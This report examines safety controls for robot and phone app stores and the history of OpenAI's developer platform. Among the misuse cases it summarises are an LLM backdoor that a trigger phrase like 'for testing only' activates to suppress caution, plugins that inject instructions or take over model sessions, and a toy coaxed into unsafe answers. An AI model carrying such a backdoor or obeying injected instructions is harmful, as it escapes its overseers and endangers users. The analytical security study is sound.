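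The person installing the software has also changed. In the 2021 study, a developer chose components and assembled them into an application, whereas an owner with no programming skill can install a finished application from Unitree's store with one press. Robots also increasingly rely on large AI models. Sinha and colleagues describe how a robot's model could inherit a backdoor from the language model it is built on, so that a harmless-looking phrase such as "for testing only" stops it from acting cautiously. A reviewer who reads the application's code would not find the backdoor, because it is in the model. A system like RTron might still limit the damage by capping the robot's speed or keeping it out of a room, regardless of the model's output.

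*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most were about physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and handling falls, and fewer addressed cybersecurity or safety standards.

### Security flaws in Unitree's robots

In September 2025 security researchers disclosed a serious flaw in the way several Unitree models set up their wireless connection. An attacker could use it to gain full control of a robot, according to Taibo's *Yushu Technology responds to robot security vulnerabilities* (2025), which uses the company's Chinese name. In a reply on 29 September, quoted in Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send out updates soon. Taibo adds that the company promised to keep improving how it manages permissions.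 Even after Unitree finishes a fix, each robot stays vulnerable until someone installs the update.

Researchers at the security company Alias Robotics also found that a G1 sent data to remote servers every five minutes. The messages they captured apparently contained battery levels, motor positions and lists of running programs. Sound, camera images and laser scans were also available on the robot in a form suitable for sending. CIIRC concludes that the risk is well documented but that not every humanoid is a spying device. It cautions that the public evidence on the G1 comes mainly from two studies, which nobody has repeated on a large scale across different software versions.

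For most organisations, CIIRC recommends putting the robot on a separate network with no direct internet access and blocking all traffic that the operator has not approved. Keeping the robot entirely offline gives the best protection against leaks but disables some of its functions. This advice conflicts with a store that sends software from the cloud to the robot. An organisation could still use the store by downloading actions through one controlled connection and testing each on a single robot before installing it on the rest. It would have to handle security updates the same way, and any delay in testing them would leave known flaws unpatched for longer.

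### What a shared flaw would do to a fleet

The wireless flaw was in firmware (the robot's built-in software) shared by four Unitree product lines, two humanoid and two four-legged. It exposed owners equally whether or not they had downloaded any actions, whereas a faulty action affects only the robots that run it.

eWeek, citing 36Kr, reports that Unitree wants to connect 100,000 robots within three years. Suppose it succeeds, and that 5,000 owners install a dance that makes the robot fall once in every 50 runs. If each owner runs the dance once a day, about 100 robots will fall on the first day. That is a correlated failure, but it unfolds over hours, so the first dozen complaints could lead Unitree to withdraw the dance before most owners had tried it. This requires owners to report falls and Unitree to be able to disable copies already on the robots. RoboStore explains how developers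 issue new versions, but not whether Unitree can remove an old one.

A firmware flaw in the same fleet would expose all 100,000 robots. If 90% of owners installed a fix within a month, 10,000 robots would remain vulnerable, probably including many that belong to the least careful owners. An attacker who could reach them over the internet could wait and use them all at once, so nobody would learn of the attack from early complaints. An attack that requires the attacker to be near the robot, as many wireless attacks do, spreads more slowly and is less likely to affect a whole fleet in a day.

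The store could spread a small breach to many robots. If an attacker took over a popular developer's account and published a tampered version of an action, owners would have little reason to distrust it. Unitree could reduce this risk by releasing each new version to a few robots first and waiting a day or two before offering it to the rest.

### Missing records

Nobody appears to publish a count of accidents or attacks involving robot applications. The security studies show that attacks are possible but don't measure how often they happen. The lack of reported injuries from Unitree's store is weak evidence of safety, because owners have no obvious place to report minor accidents. Nobody seems to publish how many times each action has been run either, so even a reliable count of injuries could not be turned into a rate.

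A store could quickly collect useful evidence about ordinary accidents. If 5,000 robots ran an action once a day, Unitree would have 30,000 runs after six days. If no run injured anyone and the runs were independent, Unitree could be about 95% confident that the risk of injury was below 1 in 10,000 per run, at least in similar rooms. The robots could record falls and collisions automatically, but Unitree would then collect more data from inside people's homes, which is what worried the security researchers. The safe runs would not help Unitree estimate the chance of a deliberate attack.

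## Phone and voice-assistant app stores, and how well checking apps works

Phone app stores have faced deliberate attackers for more than 15 years, and robot stores will probably borrow their defences. There are five main ones:

- In a review, staff or software examine an application before people can install it. They may read its code, or run it and watch what it does.
- Permissions determine which data and functions an application can use, such as the camera, the microphone or the user's location.
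- Sandboxing confines an application to its own space, so that it can't read other applications' files or alter the operating system.
- An identity check ties each application to a person or company that the platform owner can find and ban.
- Remote removal lets the owner withdraw an application from the store and sometimes delete or disable the copies people have already installed.

Each control helps with only some of the four routes to harm.

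| Control | Malicious developer | Careless developer | User who misuses a sound app | Conflict between sound apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Catches some | Catches some | No help | Little help, since reviewers usually check one app at a time |
| Permissions | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Little help | Help if an app lacks a permission that the conflict requires |
| Sandboxing | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | No help | Stops apps altering each other, but not sending a device conflicting commands |
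| Identity checks | Deter some, and make bans harder to escape | Little help | No help | No help |
| Remote removal | Works once someone finds the app | Works once someone finds the fault | Takes the app from honest users too | Works once someone identifies the conflict |

### How harmful apps get into stores

In its 2022 *Threat report on application stores*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) studied weaknesses in the checks run by app stores for phones, voice assistants, watches, televisions and games. It found malicious software even in the official stores, and judged the well-known independent phone stores riskier because their checks seemed less thorough.

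Several of its cases involve apps that changed after approval. A developer may add harmful code in an update, or an attacker may buy a popular app and exploit its users' trust. Some stores check updates less strictly than new apps. In 2015 Microsoft approved a file-sharing app called Torrenty that later pushed unwanted advertising software onto people's computers. Microsoft's rules at the time let developers change that type of app without a new review.

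In other cases the developers were honest but used a component that somebody had tampered with. Also in 2015, many Chinese developers downloaded Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps, from unofficial sources because large downloads from Apple were slow. They got an altered version that inserted malicious code, known as XcodeGhost, into every app they built with it, including banking, messaging and map apps. Apple's reviewers had examined the apps individually, but the malicious code came from a tool that the developers shared. Apple removed the infected apps and asked the developers to rebuild them with a clean copy of Xcode.

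A store's own software can be the shared component that exposes users to malicious code. In 2021 the security company Kaspersky found malicious software in the app for APKPure, an independent Android store, where it had come in with a third party's advertising code. In 2017 a researcher reported a flaw in Samsung's Tizen Store that let him push malicious code to his own Samsung television. A robot store would need to protect its own software at least as carefully as it checks the apps it distributes.

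The NCSC chose these cases as illustrations from public sources, so they show what has gone wrong but not how often. Its study also leaves out privacy and the misuse of data by legitimate companies.

### What Apple and Google report

Apple reviewed more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025, or about 25,000 a day, and rejected over 2 million of them, according to its report *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). The rejections included more than 443,000 for privacy violations and 371,000 for copying other apps, spamming or misleading users. Apple also closed 193,000 developer accounts over suspected fraud.

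Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps because they had changed after approval to commit fraud, and gives a puzzle game and a calculator as examples. By comparison, it rejected about 22,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features. The two categories don't match exactly, but the figures suggest that a store that stopped checking apps once it approved them would miss many fraudulent ones.

Google says it kept more than 1.75 million apps that broke its rules off its Play store in 2025 and banned over 80,000 developer accounts, down from 2.36 million apps and more than 158,000 accounts the year before. Google attributes the drop to deterrence, which may be right, but the numbers would also fall if attackers had become better at hiding. Apple's rejections rose slightly from 1.9 million in 2024, and heise online's *Apple on App Store fraud numbers* took the company's figures to mean that the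 danger from fraudulent apps was growing.

All these numbers come from the companies. IBTimes UK's *Apple's App Store released its annual report* points out that the figures are unaudited and that Apple and Google count in different ways. The numbers also leave out harmful apps that the reviewers missed, so Google would have published the same figure for 2025 whether its checks caught about 99% of harmful apps and let in 17,500, or caught half and let in 1.75 million.

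### The voice-assistant experiment

To find out how many bad applications a store misses, someone has to submit applications already known to be bad. Cheng, Wilson and colleagues at Clemson University did this over 15 months with Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant, and published their results in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020). Both companies let outside developers add voice applications, which Amazon calls skills and Google calls actions.

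| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking applications submitted | 234 | 381 |
| Eventually approved | 234 (100%) | 148 (39%) |
| Never approved | 0 | 233 (61%) |

Amazon eventually accepted all 234 skills, 193 of them (about 82%) on the first submission and the other 41 after resubmission, according to VPA Sec Lab's *Experiment Results*.

The way voice assistants are built partly explains the result. A phone app runs on the phone, so a reviewer can examine its code, but a voice application's main code ran on the developer's server, where neither Amazon nor Google could read it. The companies could only talk to the application and judge its answers. Developers could also change the code later without a new review.

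The researchers removed the forbidden content as soon as a skill was approved and deleted any data the skill had collected. They then tested children's applications that other developers had published. Of 755 Alexa skills, 31 (about 4%) broke the rules, as did one of 114 Google actions. These rates are probably a better guide than the approval rates to what a family would have encountered, since most developers were not trying to break the rules.

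*Researchers Snuck 234 Policy-Flouting Alexa Skills Past Amazon* similarly notes that Amazon also checked skills after publication, especially those for children, and that bad reviews or complaints made Amazon more likely to catch a harmful one. There was also a good chance that nobody would ever use a given harmful skill.

Amazon told Cheng and colleagues that it had added further checks before approval. Google promised to keep improving its processes, removed one problematic action, fixed a flaw in its systems and paid the researchers a reward. Neither company said in its reply how much its approval rate had changed, and the figures are too old to describe the stores today. The NCSC cites a later study, published in February 2021, which examined 90,194 Alexa skills and found 358 that could ask for information Amazon meant to protect with a permission. Amazon reportedly confirmed some of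 the findings and said it was working on countermeasures.

Robots that depend on a remote AI model have the same weakness as voice assistants. A reviewer can approve the program on the robot, but the robot's behaviour will change if someone later replaces the model on the server. The platform owner could host the model itself or require developers to keep each approved version unchanged until a new review.

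### Harm that review could not see

Some harmful applications use only the access that the platform owner offers to everyone. The best-known example is "thisisyourdigitallife", a personality quiz on Facebook whose developer, Aleksandr Kogan, worked with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The quiz collected data about the people who took it and their Facebook friends. Cambridge Analytica turned the data into personality scores, matched them with American voter records and used the results to target advertising.

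About 270,000 people downloaded the app, and it gathered information on up to 87 million of their friends, according to MediaPost's *Cambridge Analytica Duped Facebook Users, FTC Finds*, which attributes the 87 million figure to Facebook. In its complaint, the US consumer regulator, the FTC (2019), counts 250,000 to 270,000 users and 50 to 65 million friends. Cambridge Analytica did not contest those facts, and the FTC later ruled against it on them, so 87 million is best treated as an upper estimate. Even on the FTC's lowest figures, each user exposed roughly 200 other people on average.

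The app took the data through an interface that Facebook provided for developers, so a reviewer looking for malicious code would have found an ordinary request for permitted data. The deception was in telling people that the app would not collect their names or other identifying information, which the FTC found to be false. The later harm happened on computers that Facebook did not control, so neither a sandbox nor remote removal could reach the data.

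A narrower permission would have worked much better. Facebook announced in April 2014 that apps could no longer collect data about users' friends, but it gave existing apps another year, and the FTC alleges that Kogan's app took advantage of this. Platform owners often allow such delays because developers have built products that depend on the old access. Starting with narrow permissions and widening them is therefore safer than starting with broad ones and taking them away.

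A home robot raises the same consent problem. Its owner can agree to let an application use the camera, but the camera will also record guests, children and carers who have not agreed. A permission that gave the application people's locations but not the images would protect them better than a longer consent form.

### Identity checks outside the store

Android users can install apps from outside Google's store (sideloading), and Google is extending its identity checks to those apps. Developers must verify who they are and register their apps, or people will be unable to install them in the normal way. The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, starting with seven stores, including Google's, Samsung's and Xiaomi's. It will apply worldwide from January 2027 and spread over several months to every source of apps, according to Help Net Security's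 *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026).

Identity checks make review more effective by limiting how often a banned developer can return. Suppose review catches 90% of malicious apps. A developer who can open a new account after every ban and submit 20 apps has an 88% chance of getting at least one through, if the reviews are independent. If the store's owner can recognise the developer and refuse them after three attempts, the chance falls to 27%. The benefit will be smaller in practice because attackers can use stolen identities or front companies, as the Islamic State did to buy drones.

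Play Protect, Google's security scanner for Android phones, identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside the Play store in 2025. This is some evidence that apps from other sources are a problem. But Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, argues that existing protections, which include Play Protect, are enough. The detections show that the threat is large, not that the scanner fails to deal with it. To justify the rule, Google would need to publish how many people were harmed by apps that the scanner missed, and how many of those apps came from anonymous developers.

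In Keep Android Open's *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution* (2026), 54 organisations, including the Free Software Foundation and the Tor Project, asked Google to withdraw the rule. They object that developers will need Google's permission to reach Android users even if they never use its store, and that one company will be able to disable any app. Volunteers may be unable or unwilling to pay a fee and submit identity documents. A central register of names could endanger some of them, such as those who write privacy tools in repressive countries. F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, says it can't register apps on behalf of their developers and that the rule will end the project in its present form, according to heise online's *F-Droid*.

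Google has made some concessions. Its *Android developer verification* (2026) describes a free account for students and hobbyists that requires no government identity document. Google at first let these developers share apps with up to 20 devices, and has since raised the limit to 50. Experienced users can still install unregistered apps through a longer procedure meant to protect people from scammers who pressure them into installing something. The procedure includes a 24-hour wait, according to Cybernews' *Google faces backlash over Android lockdown plans*, presumably because few scammers can keep pressuring a victim for that long. Campaigners reply that Google can change or remove the procedure whenever it likes.

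Google says that registered apps now account for over 99% of Android installs, so most users will probably notice little. The objection could still hold, because a few very popular apps make up a large share of installs, and thousands of small projects could be among the rest.

### The cost of gatekeeping

A platform owner that can block harmful apps can also block lawful ones. According to EFF, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, at least partly because of threats from the US government, and Google followed voluntarily. EFF argues more broadly that once a company builds a system for blocking apps, governments will ask it to block the ones they dislike. A company may also use such power for its own commercial reasons, as Sony's letter to AiboPet shows.

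Companies' safety motives for controlling apps are often hard to separate from self-interest. Apple says that in a single month it blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or open apps distributed illicitly outside its own store and approved marketplaces. Some of those apps were surely dangerous, but the figure counts all such attempts, whether or not the app was harmful. When Google announced its registration rule, it was fighting a court order in a case brought by Epic Games. The order required Google to stop punishing developers who use rival stores. Registration would also give Google early information about what competitors are building.

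The European Union's Digital Markets Act limits this power. It requires the largest platform owners, including Apple and Google, to let people install apps and app stores from other companies. Owners may still protect the device and its operating system, but only with strictly necessary and proportionate measures. A scan for malicious code should pass that test fairly easily, but a rule that every developer worldwide must register with one company seems more open to challenge.

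The Act is unlikely to cover robot stores soon. It presumes that a service is important enough to regulate if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and meets other conditions. Unitree's target of 100,000 connected robots is about 0.2% of that number. Ordinary competition law still applies, but a robot manufacturer could run the only store for its machines for years without coming under the Act. An independent store would give owners an alternative, though the NCSC's findings suggest that it should have to meet minimum security standards.

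### Controls for a robot in an unfamiliar room

Identity checks should carry over to robots with little change, because they concern the developer rather than the place where the robot works. Google's limit for hobbyists may be even more useful. If an unknown developer's application can run on only 50 robots, it can harm only people near those robots. The store could raise the limit as the application builds up a record of safe use. The limit would reduce correlated failure without requiring the reviewer to predict what will go wrong. A developer could still behave well until the limit rose and then cause harm, which is one more reason to release each new version to a few robots first.

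Permissions also carry over to robots, but they need to cover movement as well as data. Permission to use the arm is too broad, because the same arm can hand someone a cup or hit them. A robot could instead grant an application a maximum speed, a maximum force and a set of rooms, and enforce those limits while the application runs, as RTron does with its safety rules. A 35-kilogram robot has 70 joules of kinetic energy at two metres per second, but only about 4.4 at half a metre per second. A speed limit therefore makes a collision much less dangerous even when nobody foresaw the obstacle, although it won't stop a slow robot from spilling boiling water.

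Sandboxing protects a robot's files and built-in software as it does a phone's, but it can't separate two applications that act in the same room. One may leave a box at the top of the stairs and another may walk the robot into it, without either leaving its sandbox. To prevent this, the robot has to check for hazards before each movement, including those created by its own earlier actions.

Removing an app remotely is riskier on a robot than on a phone. A phone app can stop at any moment, but a humanoid that stops mid-step may fall, and one that releases its grip may drop what it is carrying. The robot needs to put down its load and reach a stable position before the app stops. A store should test this shutdown sequence before it needs to withdraw an app from thousands of homes.

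Of the safeguards used in phone app stores, review loses the most effectiveness when applied to robots. It can still find malicious code, known vulnerabilities and unexplained connections to outside servers, since these don't depend on the home where the robot is used. But a reviewer can't check how an application will behave in every home, and an "approved" badge may make owners less careful about the risks in theirs. A robot store that can adopt only a few safeguards should probably prioritise limits on movement over a longer review.

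None of the five controls does much to stop an owner from using a legitimate application to stalk someone, because even a slow, gentle robot can be used for that if it has a camera.

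## OpenAI's developer platform, from staged release to cutting off developers

Applications built on the main models of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, send every request to computers that OpenAI runs, so it can inspect the requests, refuse some of them and close a developer's account. Most app stores lack this control, and OpenAI did not have it over GPT-2, an early language model that it published for anyone to download. Since GPT-2, OpenAI has repeatedly changed who may build on its models and how much it checks before an application reaches the public.

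### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called its weights). The largest version had about 1.5 billion. OpenAI held back the larger versions partly because it feared people would use the model to generate fake news, according to Synced (2019). It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in the following months and the largest on 5 November.

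*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the pauses between releases gave OpenAI time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could still change its plan to release the largest model.

OpenAI published its partners' results with the final release, and they were mixed. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, in order of size. Because the largest version scored only slightly higher than the next largest, OpenAI became more willing to release it. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and showed that it could then produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white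 supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one article in every 1,000 was machine-written, only about 2% of the flagged articles would be machine-written.

OpenAI reported no strong evidence of GPT-2 misuse after nine months. But people ran the model on their own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor them, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Other groups had released larger models by then.

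Staging let OpenAI cancel the next release but not recall the models it had already published. If it had caught a propagandist using the 774-million-parameter version in September, it could have withheld the largest version, but the propagandist would still have had a model whose text readers found almost as credible.

### Reviewing each use of GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI offered its next generation of models, GPT-3, only through an API. OpenAI (2020) explained that selling access would help pay for its research, and that few outsiders could afford to run such large models. It also considered an API "inherently safer", because the company could widen access gradually and adjust it if a model turned out to have harmful applications.

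The API began as a private beta, open only to approved customers. OpenAI reviewed every application before it went live. It considered whether this was a kind of use it supported, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer would deal with misuse, and who the end users were. OpenAI was most concerned about open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. Developers could reduce the risk with measures such as having a person check the output or restricting its length and topics. OpenAI said it would cut off uses such as harassment, spam and deception, as well as applications with too few safeguards against misuse by their own users.

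This review covered applications but not the text they produced. By March 2021, GPT-3 was generating 4.5 billion words a day for more than 300 applications, according to VentureBeat. Reading all of it at 250 words a minute would have taken 37,500 people working eight-hour days. OpenAI therefore had to rely largely on software to monitor applications after approving them.

OpenAI ended the waiting list in November 2021, so developers in supported countries could start experimenting immediately, but it still reviewed applications before launch. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to progress with safeguards, including models that followed instructions better and a free content filter for developers.

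It also banned sexual content, because its system could not reliably tell harmful cases from acceptable ones. The ban was cautious, but the same weakness would have made it harder to enforce.

### What OpenAI learned by 2022

*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is OpenAI's most useful account of early deployment, because in it the company admits which of its expectations were wrong. OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which a government or political group spreads misleading content, and for malware written with Codex, its programming model. It had since stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including some it had not anticipated and others that were more common than it expected. Its examples are spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

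As a safeguard, OpenAI limited how much text an application could generate, because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be a greater risk than long articles.

OpenAI also found that academic tests of language models often did not reflect the problems it saw in practice. Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers were using the model to write. OpenAI developed its own measures and trained software to recognise banned content. It conceded that it had filtered GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it had seen the model as an internal research project. It had also been slower to deal with some kinds of misuse when it had no clear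 policy on them.

Safety measures sometimes also helped sales. Developers overwhelmingly preferred the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained to follow users' intentions as part of its long-term safety research. Rate limits, which OpenAI introduced to curb spam, also helped customers control their spending. OpenAI warned that safety measures would not always help sales, since stronger models may take longer to test and what suits a customer may harm everyone else.

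The essay is good evidence that OpenAI's forecasts missed some common kinds of misuse, but weaker evidence of how common each kind was. "Hundreds" counts only the people OpenAI caught, and the essay gives no estimate of how many OpenAI missed. Spam for a miracle cure is probably easier to recognise than a competent influence operation, whose posts may look like ordinary political opinion. Spam will therefore appear more often in a company's records even if the two are equally common.

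### Ending the review before launch

On 1 March 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2023), OpenAI began selling developers access to the model behind ChatGPT. It also ended its review of applications, which OpenAI said in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* was possible because its automated monitoring had improved. The new model cost a tenth as much as the company's existing GPT-3.5 models.

In TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that developers had been filling in a form and waiting for the company to approve their idea "in concept", and that it had approved the overwhelming majority. In future, the spokesperson said, OpenAI would monitor applications' traffic and investigate the suspicious ones. TechCrunch pointed out that this would lighten the staff's workload and let OpenAI accept more developers, at a time when it was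 under growing pressure to make a profit.

The high approval rate is a weak argument for ending the review. If OpenAI approved 98% of 10,000 applications, it still stopped 200. The form may also have deterred people with bad intentions from applying and led others to add safeguards. To judge the review's value, OpenAI would have needed to compare harm from reviewed applications with harm from similar ones it had let through unreviewed.

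Its argument about monitoring is better. Traffic shows what an application does, including after an update, whereas a form describes only what the developer plans to do. Monitoring therefore addresses the problem of apps that change after a store approves them, but it finds nothing until somebody uses the application.

Monitoring can also conflict with privacy. On the same day, OpenAI promised to stop training on API data unless the customer agreed, and to keep the data for only 30 days by default, with stricter terms available to some customers. These are reasonable promises to a hospital or law firm. But if someone reports a harmful application two months later, the conversations that would show what happened may be gone.

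### Plugins

Three weeks later OpenAI let outside companies connect their services to ChatGPT itself. The first 12 plugins included ones from the travel site Expedia and the grocery service Instacart. Until then ChatGPT could only produce text, but with plugins it could also look up current information and take actions such as placing an order.

OpenAI acknowledged in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that a wider range of applications could increase the harm from mistaken actions. Before the launch, it had asked internal and external testers to attack the system, a practice called red-teaming. They found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. Such plugins could also carry out prompt injection, hiding instructions in text the model reads so that it obeys them instead of the user.

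OpenAI used these results to design restrictions and first gave plugin access to a small number of users and developers. It limited its own web-browsing plugin to retrieving pages, so it could not submit forms. Its plugin for running code had no internet access. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher on the red team for GPT-4, told the Financial Times (2023) that plugins risked leaving humans "out of the loop".

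In *LLM Platform Security*, the most thorough early study of the plugin store, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) listed the ways plugins, users and the platform could attack one another. They grouped the attacks by the attacker's goal, then looked for examples among the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023 and a few later ones. They read each plugin's description and technical specification, and tried out those that looked risky. They revised the list when they discovered a new kind of attack or found that one they had imagined was impossible.

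A plugin had two descriptions, one for people and one for the model. After a user enabled the plugin, ChatGPT used the second description to determine when to call the plugin and what data to send. Like the voice applications that fooled Amazon's reviewers, the plugin ran on the developer's server, where OpenAI could not inspect its code. Because the model acted on the description, a developer could attack the platform without writing malicious code. Iqbal and colleagues found a plugin that used its description to take control of the user's session with the model.

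| What a plugin could potentially do | Number of plugins |
|---|---|
| Manipulate users | 37 |
| Harvest users' data | 35 |
| Take over a user's account with another service | 27 |
| Capture requests on a whole topic | 14 |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Take over the session with the model | 6 |
| Take over a user's computer | 2 |

These are counts of plugins with a risky ability, not of attacks. Iqbal and colleagues stress that a bug, careless design or a limitation of the platform may explain the risky ability. ChatSSHPlug, for example, asked users for the password or private key to their servers so that it could manage them. That service requires some form of access, so the request alone doesn't show whether the developer meant to steal the credentials. PDF Exporter, which turned conversations into documents, received login details that appeared in one test conversation,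 although its privacy policy said it collected no personal information. The store also contained two identical plugins called Upskillr from different developers. The researchers could not tell whether the apparent copy was malicious, because its server didn't respond.

They called OpenAI's review process "frail". OpenAI thanked them but replied that the problems were not a security risk to the platform. They answered that the problems also put users and plugins at risk. At least one plugin's developer had also reported a flaw that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it. The disagreement is partly about what a platform owner is responsible for, since a plugin that collects passwords may harm users without harming OpenAI's own computers.

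### Custom GPTs and apps inside ChatGPT

OpenAI next let people make their own versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, by writing instructions in ordinary language. Users created more than 3 million in two months. The GPT Store opened on 10 January 2024, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches GPT Store, Review System, Management Tools*. Builders had to verify a name or website to list a GPT, as OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* explains. OpenAI also added a review by people and software, and users could report a GPT.

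The rules for builders prohibited GPTs that misrepresented their purpose, asked users for sensitive identifiers, or targeted children under 13. Penalties ranged from a warning to exclusion from the store (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*).

*Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) provides the best later measurement of compliance. Its automated system finds custom GPTs, sends them requests designed to test OpenAI's rules, and uses another AI model to judge the answers. Of 782 GPTs, 58.7% showed signs of breaking the rules. The researchers concentrated on romance, cybersecurity and academic work, where they had reason to expect violations, so the figure isn't an estimate for the whole store. A GPT may also fail on a request that no ordinary user ever makes.

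Rodriguez and colleagues found that most of the violations came from OpenAI's underlying models rather than from what the builders had added. A reviewer who rejected one GPT for writing a student's essay would therefore often find the same behaviour in the next. Because GPTs share a model, a flaw in it can make many of them fail in the same way, but correcting it would also improve thousands of them at once.

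In October 2025 OpenAI announced apps that run inside ChatGPT, with partners such as Spotify and the property site Zillow, according to ARY News' *OpenAI opens submissions for new ChatGPT 'App Store'* (2025). Other developers could submit apps from 17 December. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI checks each app before listing it and planned to release the first approved apps gradually from early 2026.

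OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) says an app must suit all audiences, include a privacy policy and request only the information it needs. Before connecting an app, users see what kinds of data they may share with it. They can disconnect it at any time, which ends its access immediately. But disconnecting an app can't retrieve data its developer has already copied, as was also true of the Facebook quiz that supplied Cambridge Analytica with data.

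OpenAI thus returned to checking applications before publication, but only those listed in its own directory. It does not check products that companies build on the API and sell elsewhere before their release.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI releases successive systems early to learn from their use, a policy it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this policy on a change in how the company expects AI to develop. It once expected a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because the way to make the next system safe is "to learn from the current system". OpenAI also expects early release to "give society time to adapt to changes".

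OpenAI says that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, and that some future models may be too risky to release normally. In that case, it might test them in secure settings, restrict them to trusted users, or release only tools that the models helped develop.

The record so far partly supports this case, because some of the important findings came from public use but others came from experiments or limited trials.

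| Finding | How people discovered it | Did it need public access? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 could learn to write extremist propaganda | Partners' experiment | No |
| Plugins could send fraudulent email or inject instructions | Red-teaming before launch | No |
| Limits on text length did little to prevent rule-breaking | Pilot study with a few customers | Only limited access |
| Misuse included spam for dubious medical products | Monitoring of GPT-3's users | Yes |
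| Some plugins asked users for passwords | Academics' study of the plugin store | No, since a reviewer could have found it |

Testing was good at showing that a kind of harm was possible, but OpenAI could not easily have learned from a red team which kinds people would actually attempt, because red-team members attack what they think is important. It learned that from use. Even so, one of the most useful corrections in the 2022 essay came from a small trial. Testing also takes time, which a company in a hurry may not want to spend. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI had been testing GPT-4 since the model finished training in August 2022. It released the model the following March.

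OpenAI attributes its caution over GPT-2 to the old belief in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who worked on GPT-2's release, criticised this account in March 2025. He said the staged release was itself an early case of iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned. OpenAI's 2019 statements support him, since they describe the pauses as time to study risks, not as preparation for a sudden jump.

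More importantly, he objected to where OpenAI placed the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI was treating worries as alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and called that a very dangerous attitude to advanced AI. The history of the API gives this worry some support. OpenAI cited a lack of strong evidence of misuse when it released the largest GPT-2, and a high approval rate when it stopped reviewing applications, but neither could reveal a rare, severe harm.

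OpenAI also benefits financially from the policy it recommends, and said in 2020 that the API was a source of revenue. This doesn't make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to want outside evidence, such as the plugin study, before accepting its judgement that its monitoring is good enough.

### The teddy bear

FoloToy, a Singapore toy company, sold a talking teddy bear called Kumma that used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported on the bear in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Its testers got Kumma to explain where to find knives, pills and matches, and how to light a match. In longer conversations, the bear discussed sexual subjects in detail.

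Within days, OpenAI told the group that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy took its products off the market and announced a safety audit. It was selling Kumma again before the end of the month, after what it described as a week of review and testing. Futurism reported that the bear's settings now offered newer OpenAI models, so OpenAI had apparently restored the company's access. OpenAI did not publish the evidence it had relied on.

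The withdrawal came quickly after PIRG published its findings, but by then the bear was already on sale, and there is no public sign that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged it. Automated monitoring may have trouble detecting that a user is a child. A question about where to find matches is harmless from an adult planning a barbecue, and the model's answer breaks no obvious rule unless one knows that it was given through a children's toy.

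Under the review that OpenAI abolished in 2023, developers had to say who their end users were, so FoloToy would have had to mention children. OpenAI could then have required tests of long conversations before the toy went on sale, since a form alone would not have revealed what the bear said after a long conversation. OpenAI could reintroduce a review only for products aimed at children and others where an error could injure someone, without making every developer wait.

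The case also involves a careless developer rather than a malicious one. FoloToy presumably wanted to sell a safe toy, and it had a reason to cooperate because its supplier could stop the bear from talking.

### The voice-controlled gun

In January 2025, videos spread online of a motorised mount that aimed and fired a rifle in response to spoken commands. Its developer, known as STS 3D, had connected it to OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets an application hold a spoken conversation with a model. In one video he told the system they were under attack from two directions, and it swung the gun and fired what appeared to be blanks.

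OpenAI told Futurism that it had identified the violation itself and ordered the developer to stop before the reporter asked about it. It did not say how it found the project or how long the gun had been connected, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly it acted. The videos were already public, and OpenAI may have learned of the gun from them rather than from its monitoring. Like the art collective that armed a Boston Dynamics robot, this developer publicized what he had built, which made it easy to detect.

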